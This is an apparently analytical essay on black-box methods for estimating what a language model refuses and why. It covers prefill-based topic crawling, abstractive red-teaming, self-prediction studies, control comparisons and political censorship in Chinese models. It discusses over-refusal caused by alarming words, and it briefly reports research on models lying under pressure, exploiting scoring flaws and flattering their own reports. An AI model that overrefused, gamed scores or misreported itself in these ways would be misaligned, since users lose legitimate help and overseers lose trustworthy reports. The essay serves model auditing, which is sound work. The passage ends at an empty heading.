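A violation rate measures how often behaviour departs from the intended scope under the test's conditions. It does not measure the constraint's extent, because adversarial conversations are very different from ordinary traffic. An overall rate also does not show whether the model refuses too much or too little, since a specification can require help as well as restraint and either error violates it. The method also requires the text of the rule, which nobody outside the library would have. Even a published rule suggests no probes for effects its writers did not foresee, such as the recipe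 model's loss of knowledge about what chefs cook with.

### Searching for refused topics

Rager and colleagues designed their Iterated Prefill Crawler to find refused topics without a list of candidates. It relies on prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. An opening such as "Okay, I should avoid the following topics:" makes a list the natural continuation. The crawler repeats a cycle of three operations:

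1. Generation. The crawler takes a random term from its collection, which at the start contains only "a sensitive topic", and asks the model about it with a prefilled reply. It keeps the first ten items that the model lists.
2. Deduplication. The crawler translates Chinese terms into English and discards any term whose embedding is too close to that of a term it already has.
3. Refusal check. For each new term, the model writes six requests for assistance, and the crawler sends them back to the model. If the model refuses to write or to carry out at least half of the six, the crawler lists the term as refused and can use it to start another cycle.

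Afterwards, a language model groups the listed terms into topics. The refusal check is needed because a model's list of forbidden subjects may be wrong. An earlier version of the check inserted each term into a template such as "What do you think of [topic]?" It detected refusals about fraud or misinformation but missed refusals triggered by the form of a request, such as an incomplete question.

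The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety-training data cover 36 refused topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the results by category add up to 30, which matches the reported recall (the share of known topics found) of 0.83. Asking the model what it refuses found 28, a recall of about 0.77, and took fewer prompts. A difference of two topics on one model is weak evidence that the crawler works better. Its success was clearer on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on politically sensitive Chinese subjects that direct questions did not reveal.

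Overestimating the constraint's scope does not lower recall. A crawler that found 30 of Tulu's topics and listed two others would have the same recall as one that found the same 30 and listed 270 others. Precision, the share of listed topics that the constraint really covers, would be 94% for the first crawler and 10% for the second. Rager and colleagues report precision for detecting duplicate terms and for predicting refusals from a model's missing reasoning, but not for the listed topics. Precision for the topics would also be hard to calculate, because a listed topic that is absent from the training data may be a mistake, or the refusals may really have spread to it, as they did in the political experiment. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawler cannot identify the source of a refusal.

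There is reason to suspect that precision is well below 100%. The check asks for assistance with a term, and models are much more likely to refuse a request for assistance with "weapons" than a question about their history, but the rule then puts the whole term on the list. The threshold is also easy to reach by chance. If a model refuses 30% of requests about a term, independently of one another, it has a 26% chance of refusing at least three out of six. The library assistant refused 30% of questions about the author's other affairs with or without the constraint, so a crawler would have about a one in four chance of listing them on each check.

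The raw lists contain some odd entries too. DeepSeek's include "Any possible problems" and a complete apology for not being able to answer. The English translation of Llama 3.3's list includes a refusal to provide information about horses, but the Chinese original uses the usual word for Trojan horse malware, which was translated literally. Someone who read only the English list might have reported that the constraint was broader than it is.

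The crawler can nevertheless find refusals that a developer has missed. Perplexity had checked with a fixed benchmark that its R1-1776 model was free of political censorship, but the crawler found refusals in ten groups of politically sensitive topics in a version compressed to 8-bit numbers. The uncompressed version refused none of the ten. The benchmark result may therefore have been correct for the version Perplexity tested, while many users were getting the compressed one through its public service. Perplexity fixed this in April 2025.

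Testers can use prefilling only where a model's developer allows it, because it requires slightly more access than sending prompts and reading replies. In 2025, Anthropic offered it to outside developers, while OpenAI, Google and xAI did not.

### Searching for categories of query

A list of topics misses constraints that depend on the language or form of a request. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of request described by plain statements, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They were looking for replies that break a principle of good character, such as not being sexist, but a tester could adapt the method by having the search score refusals instead.

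In the search, one model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries that fit them. Both were trained on 1.4 million public user queries. The target model answers the queries, and a third model scores how badly each answer breaks the principle. A category's score is the average over 16 queries, which makes it less likely that a category scores highly because of one peculiar prompt.

Rahn and colleagues compared two ways of finding high-scoring categories. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category model to propose better ones. The second keeps the five worst query-and-answer pairs found so far and prompts a strong language model to identify what the queries have in common. It then tests subsets of those shared features, along with some random categories. Testing subsets helps show which features matter. In one case, Rahn and colleagues found that questions about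 future technology were far more likely to draw predictions of AI rule when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

With 102,400 queries to the target model, reinforcement learning and the iterative method both found worse behaviour than random sampling did. For Llama 3.1 8B and the principle against advocating AI supremacy, the highest category score was 11.7 with reinforcement learning, 10.9 with the iterative method and 2.9 with random sampling. These scores have no natural unit and can be compared only within one principle. They don't measure how often the model violates the principle or how far the constraint extends.

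To calculate how much a category contributes to the constraint's extent, a tester would need the category's attributable refusal rate and its share of real traffic. Rahn and colleagues note that a common category with rare failures can matter as much as a rare category with frequent ones. A search that rewards a high average score will find the rare category and miss the common one. Random sampling was the worst of the three methods at finding failures, but only its queries could give a fair average over something like ordinary traffic. The highest scores from a search also tend to be overestimates, which would distort an estimate of extent based on them.

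### Why the estimates may be too large

These designs have weaknesses in common, and together they support an argument that black-box tests tend to overestimate scope:

1. Testers concentrate their probes where they expect refusals.
2. Some of the refusals they find there have other causes, such as an external filter or general caution about a sensitive subject.
3. Wording, random sampling and labelling errors add false refusals. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that refusals of one task by Claude Opus 5.5 went from 1% to 89% of calls when the prompt presented a gamble before the safe option. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older models refused more often when the prompt did not force them to choose an answer.
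4. Testers send too few probes outside the suspected area to discover that the model refuses there as well, or to see where the refusals stop.

If all four premises hold, a tester will tend to attribute too many refusals to the constraint and draw its boundary too far out. The error could still be small relative to the constraint's true scope if that scope is wide. On the third premise, chance and wording can hide refusals as well as create them, so they inflate an estimate only if they create more refusals than they hide or if the tester follows up refusals more than answers. The following sections examine the evidence for each premise separately.

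## What a model says it will refuse

A tester who wants to know what the library assistant avoids can ask it for a list of rules ("What do you not discuss?"), or show it a particular request and ask whether it would refuse. Only the assistant's replies to the requests themselves are evidence of r1, the model's actual refusal rate. Its list, its predictions and its replies may disagree.

### Listing the rules

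*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compares four models' stated rules with their behaviour. For each of 45 categories of harmful request, a questionnaire asked each model when it would refuse, when it would comply and whether the framing of a request mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, then sorted the answers into absolute rules, rules with exceptions and statements too vague to test. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with 87% of its decisions.

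Llama 3.3 70B claimed it would always refuse requests in 36 of the 45 categories, and DeepSeek claimed the same for 34. The behavioural test had ten harmful prompts per category, so if these claims were true, Llama would have refused at least 80% of the prompts and DeepSeek at least 76%. Llama refused 56% and DeepSeek 66%. For example, DeepSeek claimed that it always refused to promote a religion, but it wrote a Facebook post praising Hinduism. A tester who relied on these claims would overestimate the constraint's scope.

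Mittal's consistency scores look worse than this, at 0.25 for Llama and 0.29 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect. But they mostly reflect some 9,000 reworded prompts, including misspelt and translated ones, which all four models refused much less often. Mittal acknowledges that the questionnaire, which required precise rules, may have pushed the models towards absolute claims.

The list a model gives can also be incomplete. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 94% of the original prompts but gave no usable rule for 13 categories. The recipe model that had learned to avoid five ingredients could hardly name any of them.

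### Predicting the reply to a given request

Predictions about specific requests are easier to check. Gondil's *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* tested them with 300 requests, each in three wordings, across five levels of harm. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each had 900 trials. Llama 3.1 405B had 1,070 because it received some extra variants.

In each trial, the model first received the request and predicted whether it would refuse, adding a confidence rating and a harm rating from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a fresh context, without its prediction, and replied. An automated classifier sorted the replies into full refusals, partial refusals, partial compliance and full compliance. The main analysis counted both full and partial refusals as refusals.

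The measures d′ and c from signal detection theory suit this design too. H is now the share of refused requests that the model had predicted it would refuse, and F is the share of answered requests that it had predicted it would refuse. A high d′ means that the predictions separate refused requests from answered ones well, and a negative c means that the model leans towards predicting refusal.

Suppose that two versions of the library assistant each refuse 20 of 100 questions and answer 80:

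| | Refusals predicted among the 20 refused | Refusals predicted among the 80 answered | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 19 | 16 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2.5 | −0.40 |
| Version B | 16 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.5 | +0.40 |

Both versions are equally good at telling the two groups apart. But version A predicts 35 refusals, 75% too many, while version B predicts 20, the correct number. A positive c therefore doesn't mean the predicted total is too small. Answered questions usually outnumber refused ones, so even a low F produces a fair number of false predictions of refusal, which can offset the misses.

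Gondil gives error counts for only two of the models, Sonnet 4 (60 false predictions of refusal and 3 missed refusals) and GPT-5.2 (45 and 55). The approximate totals in the last two columns are calculated from these counts or, for Sonnet 4.5, from the published d′, c and accuracy.

| Model | d′ | c | Accuracy | Actual refusals | Predicted refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 235 | 292 |
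| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 235 | 230 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 360 | 350 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | unclear | unclear |

Sonnet 4 and Llama predicted more refusals than they made, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predicted slightly too few. Sonnet 4 overpredicted by about a quarter. Llama's figures are slightly inconsistent, because its d′ and c imply that F was about 22%, but its accuracy on requests that it consistently answered implies about 31%. Llama overpredicted refusal the most on either figure.

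This result depends on how one counts partial refusals, such as declining a request but offering something related. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, with GPT-5.2 falling to 56.8%, but by only 0.3 points for Llama. This stricter rule can add errors only where a model predicted a refusal and then refused partially. So of the roughly 230 requests Sonnet 4.5 predicted it would refuse, it fully refused at most about 100, and GPT-5.2 fully refused at most about 70 of its predicted 350. Under the stricter rule, all four models predict more refusals than they make.

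The confidence ratings were useful for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating in 85% of trials, and its predictions in those trials were right 98.3% of the time. But Llama's most confident predictions were right only 76.3% of the time, which was below its overall accuracy, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

### Predictions near the boundary

Sonnet 4's errors in predicting its own refusals were concentrated at the two levels of harm where a tester would look for the boundary. It was wrong in 9.0% of trials at the middle level and 20.7% at the level above. Gondil reports actual refusal rates of 0.3% and 57% for these levels without naming the model, but the totals fit Sonnet 4. If the rates are Sonnet 4's, the model predicted refusal for about 9% of the middle-level requests, nearly all of which it answered, and for about three quarters of the requests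 at the next level. A tester who relied on these predictions would conclude that the constraint is broader than it is.

Predictions were also less useful for requests that the model refused in some wordings and answered in others. If a model refuses one wording out of three, always predicting that it will answer is right 67% of the time. On such requests, GPT-5.2's predictions were right 66% of the time, Sonnet 4's 75% and Sonnet 4.5's 78%. The Claude figures are rough, since each Claude model had only 32 to 38 requests that it refused in one or two of the three wordings.

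Gondil describes this weakness as a steep fall in d′, which for GPT-5.2 went from 1.78 on requests it consistently answered to 0.51 on those it refused once in three. The 0.51 is low, but the comparison is unsound. GPT-5.2 refused none of the three wordings of a request it consistently answered, so there were no refusals to predict and H is undefined. The correction Gondil used for extreme rates sets H to one half in this case, so the 1.78 reflects only how rarely the model predicted a refusal.

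The paper also concludes that models' refusals are rarely ambiguous, because at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. The design can't support this. Each wording drew one reply, so a request with three wordings can only have a rate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A request that a model refuses exactly half the time would show a rate of 1/3 or 2/3 75% of the time. GPT-5.2 had 75 requests at these two rates, which is the number one would expect if 100 of the 300 requests had a true rate of 50%, though that is unlikely.

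The only exception is a question about explosives, which Sonnet 4.5 seems to have refused half the time. A rate of one half requires an even number of replies, so one may be missing. The reported total of 3,754 trials is also 16 fewer than the sum of the four models' trials. The gap is slightly more informative for Llama, because its extra variants made middle rates possible for some requests, but for the other three models it is an artefact of the method.

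### Whether the model knows itself

A model can have a high d′ without special knowledge of its own behaviour. Gondil's requests ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and most people could guess which ones an AI system would refuse. Given the refusal rates above, someone who had never used Sonnet 4 would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 was, if they predicted refusal for every request at the two highest levels of harm. Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own replies more accurately, but Gondil didn't test whether another model could have predicted them equally well.

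Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made that comparison with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used nine tests of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a scoring system. None of the tests measures refusal itself. For each test, the models predicted how often they would show the behaviour in each of a range of situations, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

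When a model had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04, practically zero. It rose to 0.24 when the model saw the exact test items. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The three newest models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

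On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only the description did give rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar interpret this as a bias towards flattering answers. Such a bias could also explain why models claim to refuse harmful requests that they actually answer, since refusing those looks responsible. For a constraint that looks bad, such as political censorship, the bias might instead lead models to deny that the constraint exists. No one has tested this for refusals.

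Researchers disagree about whether training can give a model better knowledge of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models. It cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and found that each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The dispute matters little to an outside tester, who has to question a commercial model without training it further.

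### Using the answers to choose probes

In ordinary testing, asking a model whether it would refuse a request takes one message, the same as sending the request, and the actual reply is better evidence. Models are bad at estimating what they would have decided if the prompt had been different, so *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) lets them test this directly by sending the altered prompt to a fresh copy of themselves and reading the result.

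Even if a model predicted its own refusals perfectly, the tester would learn only r1, the refusal rate with the constraint, and would still need r0, the rate without it, to measure scope.

A list of suspected refusals is more useful, provided that the tester checks every item. While preparing an experiment, Jordan had Claude Opus 5 write 40 questions that it expected to find hard to answer, then sent each one to the same model four times. Only nine (22.5%) drew a clear refusal in at least one attempt, so counting all 40 as refused would have overstated the number more than fourfold. Still, finding nine real refusals is a reasonable result for so little work.

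Showing examples of a model's earlier refusals to another model can produce better questions than asking the first model what it would refuse. Jordan showed GPT-5.6 Sol some questions that Opus 5 had declined and some that it had answered, and 28 of the 40 new questions GPT-5.6 Sol wrote (70%) were usable. When each new question had to combine a different type of institution with a different allegation, only 41 of 180 (23%) were usable. Opus 5's own suggestions were usable about as often as that, so the 70% may partly reflect questions that stayed close to the examples.

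The crawler that Rager and colleagues built also uses a model's answers only as suggestions to check. For the library, a tester could ask the assistant which subjects it avoids and which ones a library's chat assistant would typically avoid, since the second question may bring up subjects that the first does not. The tester would then send several questions on each suggested subject, and others on subjects that neither list mentions, because the assistant, like the recipe model, may be unable to name its constraint.

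## Refusals with another cause, and the comparisons that remove them

Neither searching for refused topics nor asking the model to list them shows what caused a refusal. Yadav and colleagues observe that researchers still lack systematic methods for telling safety refusals from politically motivated ones, and the same problem arises with other constraints. A tester therefore has to consider what else could cause a refusal, and then find a comparison in which those other causes are present but the constraint is not.

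### What else makes a model refuse

The obvious alternative explanation for a refusal is general caution. Developers train models to be careful with whole classes of request, such as accusations against living people, and a probe about a sensitive subject will often fall into one of these classes. The library assistant's reluctance to gossip about the author is an example of this caution.

A second constraint can also cause a refusal. Suppose the library's developer separately trained the assistant not to give legal advice, and a reader asks whether she could bring the same claim as in the author's lawsuit. Either rule could cause the refusal. If the rule on legal advice would have caused it anyway, the rule on the lawsuit adds nothing and d is zero for that prompt. Overlapping constraints can therefore hide each other's effects as well as inflate them.

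The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) contains a real case of this ambiguity. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about five that do not. The gap could come from a constraint on criticising repressive governments, but a general tendency not to help users break the law might produce much the same result. According to the Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board chose the restrictive countries because they enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The models' explanations don't show which cause is responsible, since some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders and then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles.

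Some apparent refusals occur because the model doesn't know the answer. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, researchers asked 14 models to "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, and another model labelled 3.3% of the replies as refusals. The researchers read some of these and found replies in which the model said it did not know the person. In one case the prompt had misspelt the name of Clara Petacci, Mussolini's mistress, and Mistral's reply described the limits of its training data. In another, Gemini pointed out that there were two famous people called Michael Collins. Neither reply is evidence of a constraint. The researchers add that admitted ignorance can't always be dismissed, because a model may admit it about some figures and invent facts about others.

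An external filter can add refusals. The same researchers queried Gemini with its adjustable safety filters switched off, then with the default filters, which people using the app cannot change. Gemini refused more often and returned far more error messages with the filters on. But the two runs also used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole difference. The error messages are better evidence of filtering than the overall refusal rate.

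A model may omit something because it isn't relevant, as with soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon dish. In the study of political figures, a crime or achievement therefore counted as expected only if at least 80% of the models that described the person mentioned it. By this standard, GPT-4o left out an expected crime for 9% of 310 figures from one group of developed countries.

Such a consensus can be a poor substitute for what an unconstrained model would say. The models with the most omissions also tended to write shorter replies, and the analysis did not correct for length. Only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any crime that enough models mentioned, so a single omission changes a model's rate for that group by 11 percentage points. Most of the models were Western, which the researchers say may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models. If most models avoid a fact, there is no consensus,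 so leaving it out does not count as an omission.

### Four comparisons

Four comparisons can remove some of these causes. The table lists them roughly in order of strength.

| Comparison | What it removes | What it can leave in | Open to an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before the constraint was trained | Causes present in both versions | Effects of anything else the developer changed | Rarely |
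| The same model without the instruction | Causes other than the instruction | Any learned constraint, which acts in both conditions | Only if the tester controls the instructions |
| A similar model from elsewhere | Caution that both models share | Differences in training, caution and filters | Yes |
| Matched control probes in the tested model | The model's general readiness to refuse | Extra caution about the target subject | Yes |

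An earlier version of the model, as used in the training experiments, gives the best estimate of r0 if the developer changed nothing else. Outsiders can occasionally access an older commercial version, but an update usually changes many things at once.

Deleting an instruction works just as well when the constraint is that instruction, as with the goblin rule in Codex. The library's reader cannot delete instructions, because the library controls them.

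That leaves comparison models and control probes, which any outsider can use. A comparison model lacks the constraint but otherwise resembles the tested model as closely as possible. A matched control probe matches the target probe in sensitivity, form and length but falls outside the suspected constraint. For a question about the author's lawsuit, the control might be the same question about a lawsuit against an equally famous musician. If the assistant refuses both equally often, the rule probably isn't specific to the author. Controls should also be as obscure as the targets, or the assistant's ignorance of a target will look like a constraint.

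### Subtracting both baselines

A tester can combine the two comparisons. Suppose the tested model refuses 40% of target probes and 15% of controls, while the comparison model refuses 22% and 12%.

| | Target probes | Control probes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Comparison model | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Difference | 18 points | 3 points | 15 points |

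If the controls matched the targets perfectly in sensitivity, a model without the constraint would refuse both equally often. The comparison model's 10 points suggest that the targets are more sensitive. Subtracting them from the tested model's 25 leaves 15 points, an estimate that economists call a difference-in-differences:

d ≈ (40 − 15) − (22 − 12) = 15

Attributing the whole 40% to the constraint would overstate its effect by 25 points. Using only the comparison model would give an estimate of 18 points, 3 of which come from extra caution that the tested model also shows on the controls. Using only the controls would give an estimate of 25 points.

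The calculation assumes that, without the constraint, the tested model's refusal rate would also have risen by 10 points from controls to targets. That puts r0 for the target probes at 25%. The assumption can fail in several ways:

- The comparison model has the same constraint. If 6 of its 22 points come from that constraint, the rise without it is only 4 points. Then r0 is 19% and the true effect is 21 points.
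- The constraint reaches the controls. If it causes 5 of the tested model's 15 points there, r0 is 20% and the true effect is 20 points.
- The tested model is generally more cautious about sensitive subjects. If its rate would have risen by 18 points without the constraint, r0 is 33% and the true effect is only 7 points.

The estimate can therefore be too small as well as too large. It also depends on assuming that caution adds the same number of percentage points to both models' refusal rates. Caution might instead multiply the odds of refusal. The comparison model's odds roughly double from controls to targets, and applying the same factor to the tested model gives an r0 of about 27% and an effect of about 13 points. The two assumptions give similar estimates here, but the estimates can differ widely when any of the rates is close to 0% or 100%.

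A tester can check the assumption by running the calculation on two sets of probes that both lie outside the constraint. The result should be near zero if the assumption holds. Repeating the main calculation with several comparison models is also worthwhile, because a result that depends on using one particular model deserves little confidence.

### Comparison models with the same constraint

For political constraints, finding a clean comparison model is hard. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) includes some of the Oversight Board's results for individual models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against the Saudi crown prince, but wrote all five against Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country. If a Chinese model refused all five flyers against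 Xi, its refusal rate for those requests would be the same as Claude Sonnet 4's but 100 percentage points higher than Grok 4 Fast's.

Training data may be one way such behaviour spreads between models. Osmonbekov also describes a *Nature* study by Waight and colleagues, who found Chinese state media in a public training dataset. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than those of the original model. This shows that a model can pick up a government's preferences without its developer adding a rule, but it does not explain Claude's behaviour over the flyers, because favourable answers are not refusals. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence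 of censorship bias in every model tested, based partly on a text classifier that was 91% accurate.

### A gap between countries and a gap within models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed use of these comparisons in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. To find out whether Chinese models were cautious about politics in particular or about everything, they tested four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max), four American ones (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) and two small open-weight models.

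Their comparison between countries used 58 requests for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating an election or staging a coup, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity, such as hacking. They matched the severity of the two sets overall, without matching the content of each pair. The refusal rates were:

| Developed in | Political requests | Non-political requests | Difference |
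|---|---|---|---|
| China | 88.8% | 100.0% | −11.2 points |
| United States | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 points |

The difference-in-differences is −11.2 − (−29.6) = 18.4 points, which suggests that the Chinese models were more cautious about politics in particular. But with only four models per country, the result could depend on which models the researchers happened to test. To check this, they ran a randomization test, recalculating the gap for each of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese". About a quarter of the labellings gave a gap at least as large as the real one (p = 0.243), so a gap of 18.4 points could easily arise by chance.

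This is because the estimate mostly reflects how willing two American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, were to help with political harm. GPT-5.5 and Claude each refused political requests about 10 percentage points less often than control requests, almost the same as the average of 11 for the Chinese models. The difference was 34 points for GPT-4o and 64 for Gemini, which refused only 21% of the political requests. Leaving out GPT-4o reduced the estimate to 16.8 points, and leaving out Gemini as well reduced it to −0.9. Judging by the published rates, every relabelling that gives a gap of at least 18.4 points in either direction puts these two models in the same group.

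All four Chinese models refused every control, so the controls could not measure how much more cautious these models were in general. A refusal rate can't go above 100%, so the subtraction removed only 5.7 points for general caution, even if the real difference was larger.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment compared each model with itself. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, covering 18 policy topics. Half were for help organising other people, for instance in a petition or a strike, and half were for help with solitary work, such as an opinion piece for a local newspaper. The user either supported or opposed the government's policy. Each request had three versions, set in China (for example, Beijing and Shanghai), a foreign democracy (Washington and Atlanta) or a fictional place (Kingsport and Fairhaven). The versions differed only in the two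 city names and the name of the government. Two prompts that differ only in the feature under test are called a minimal pair.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moving a request from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Kimi, for example, gave a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The comparison with fictional places shows that unfamiliar city names do not explain the increase.

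This result depends much less on which models the researchers included, because each model serves as its own baseline. The increase was 38 points for Doubao, 58 for Qwen, 74 for Kimi and 79 for DeepSeek. Dropping any one of the four would leave an average between 56 and 70 points. A minimal pair within one model can therefore be better evidence than a comparison model. Control probes come last in the general ranking, but that ranking assumes controls that only roughly match the targets.

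The 62 points still aren't a clean measure of a constraint from Chinese developers. The American models also refused more when the setting was China, by 23 points. If any model would show that extra caution, the Chinese models' excess is 62 − 23 = 39 points. If the American models have instead absorbed the same constraint, subtracting their 23 points removes part of its effect. Liu and colleagues also counted blocks by a provider's content filter as refusals, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these from the model's own refusals. The design shows that the setting changes how often the models refuse, but it doesn't show whether Chinese regulation is the reason.

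The size of the effect also depends on the language. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between the Chinese and foreign settings fell to 18.4 points (coincidentally the same as the estimate between countries). Replies in Chinese more often gave hedged, partial help, and counting those as refusals raised the gap to 32.3 points.

### Criticism without a call to organise

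Liu and colleagues also tested a more specific hypothesis about the constraint's scope. Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism of the government but suppress posts that could bring people together for collective action. If the models had learned this distinction, they would refuse requests to organise and answer requests to express an opinion.

The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests for solitary work, a difference of 27 points. This difference was similar whether the user supported or opposed the government. But it varied much more between models than the effect of the setting did, ranging from 49 points for Doubao to −2 for DeepSeek.

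As controls, the researchers used 12 requests about apolitical activities, such as a charity book drive for a library. Organising raised refusals of these requests by 8 percentage points, which left about 19 points specific to politics. The political part of the effect is uncertain because the 8 points amount to two extra refusals in 24 replies, and a test that accounted for having only four models gave p = 0.26.

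The constraint also covered requests that didn't involve organising. Averaged over the three settings, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests that opposed the government's policy without involving anyone else. They refused 24% of the same requests when the user supported the policy. For solitary work on apolitical subjects, the published estimates imply a rate of about 4%, or one refusal in 24 replies. General caution about writing tasks can't explain a gap this large. A tester who assumed that the models followed the rule found in research on social media would underestimate the constraint's scope.

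The researchers also tested whether the models could tell criticism from organising, by giving them Chinese versions of the requests and asking only for a classification. Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi could, and correctly labelled 95% of the solitary requests as not organising anyone. Doubao refused to classify the 36 requests to organise political activity in China in 61 of 72 attempts (two per request), so the test can't rule out that it failed to understand the difference.

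### When a comparison between countries works

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found a much clearer gap between Chinese and American models. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 conversations each. With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

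The choice of comparison model hardly matters in Pan and Xu's study, because all five American models refused so rarely. Each of the four Chinese models refused more often than every American one. This would be true of only one of the 126 ways to pick four models from the nine, so a randomization test on the raw rates would give a p-value of about 0.008. The kind of request probably explains much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result. Pan and Xu asked for information ("Please tell me about..."), which the American models had little reason to refuse. Liu and colleagues' comparison used harmful requests, and the American models differed widely in how often they refused those.

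A low refusal rate in the American models does not by itself rule out other causes in the Chinese ones. Pan and Xu therefore marked 30 of their questions as less sensitive and found that the two groups of models differed much less on those. This informal difference-in-differences counts against the idea that the Chinese models were less capable or refused more of everything. They also repeated the questions in English, since gaps in Chinese-language training data should matter less in English. The models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between the two groups of models.

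The less sensitive questions are imperfect controls because their subjects are often better known. The full list in Pan and Xu's supplement includes Mao Zedong, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* among the less sensitive subjects, and a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu among the sensitive ones. Pan and Xu also counted short replies containing "I do not know" as refusals, so real ignorance about obscure events could have added to the gap in refusal rates. The American models' low rates don't rule this out, because those models may have made up an answer where a Chinese model replied that it did not know.

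Subtracting the controls can also understate the constraint's effect, if the constraint applies to some of the control questions. The controls include questions about Xi Jinping and Taiwan, which a political constraint might well cover. Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by checking that Baidu, China's censored search engine, returned information about them, but a model's developer may be more cautious than a search engine.

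Pan and Xu also report, without any comparison, that DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao may have been the reason. A tester could check this by asking DeepSeek the same question about the Badaling section, then asking both questions of a model from another country.

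## How wording and context move the boundary

Even with good controls, a tester can create or remove refusals by changing a probe's wording, task or language, the messages before it, or the system prompt. If any of these differs between the target probes and the controls, the tester will mistake its effect for the constraint's when subtracting the control results.

### Alarming words

Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and a model can learn to refuse in response to phrases that merely occur in those requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such phrases refusal triggers and treats them as a cause of over-refusal.

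Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word affects refusal in eight open-weight models. They took harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. This comparison is needed because prompts chosen for being refused tend to draw fewer refusals on a second try, whatever the edit. They used the models' internal activations to choose which word to replace, so the figures describe especially influential words, not typical ones.

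Adding a word can have a larger effect. The researchers took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and appended the words that ranked as most alarming in their measurements. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request.

A tester can control for an alarming word with a minimal pair that swaps it for a plain synonym, and a second pair that swaps an unimportant word. This is a better control than avoiding a standard list of alarming words. The ten words in that experiment included none of the 99 that the researchers had compiled from the categories of two safety benchmarks, and the models differed in which words affected them most. If the target probes have to contain an alarming word, the control probes should contain it too.

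### Stability across paraphrases

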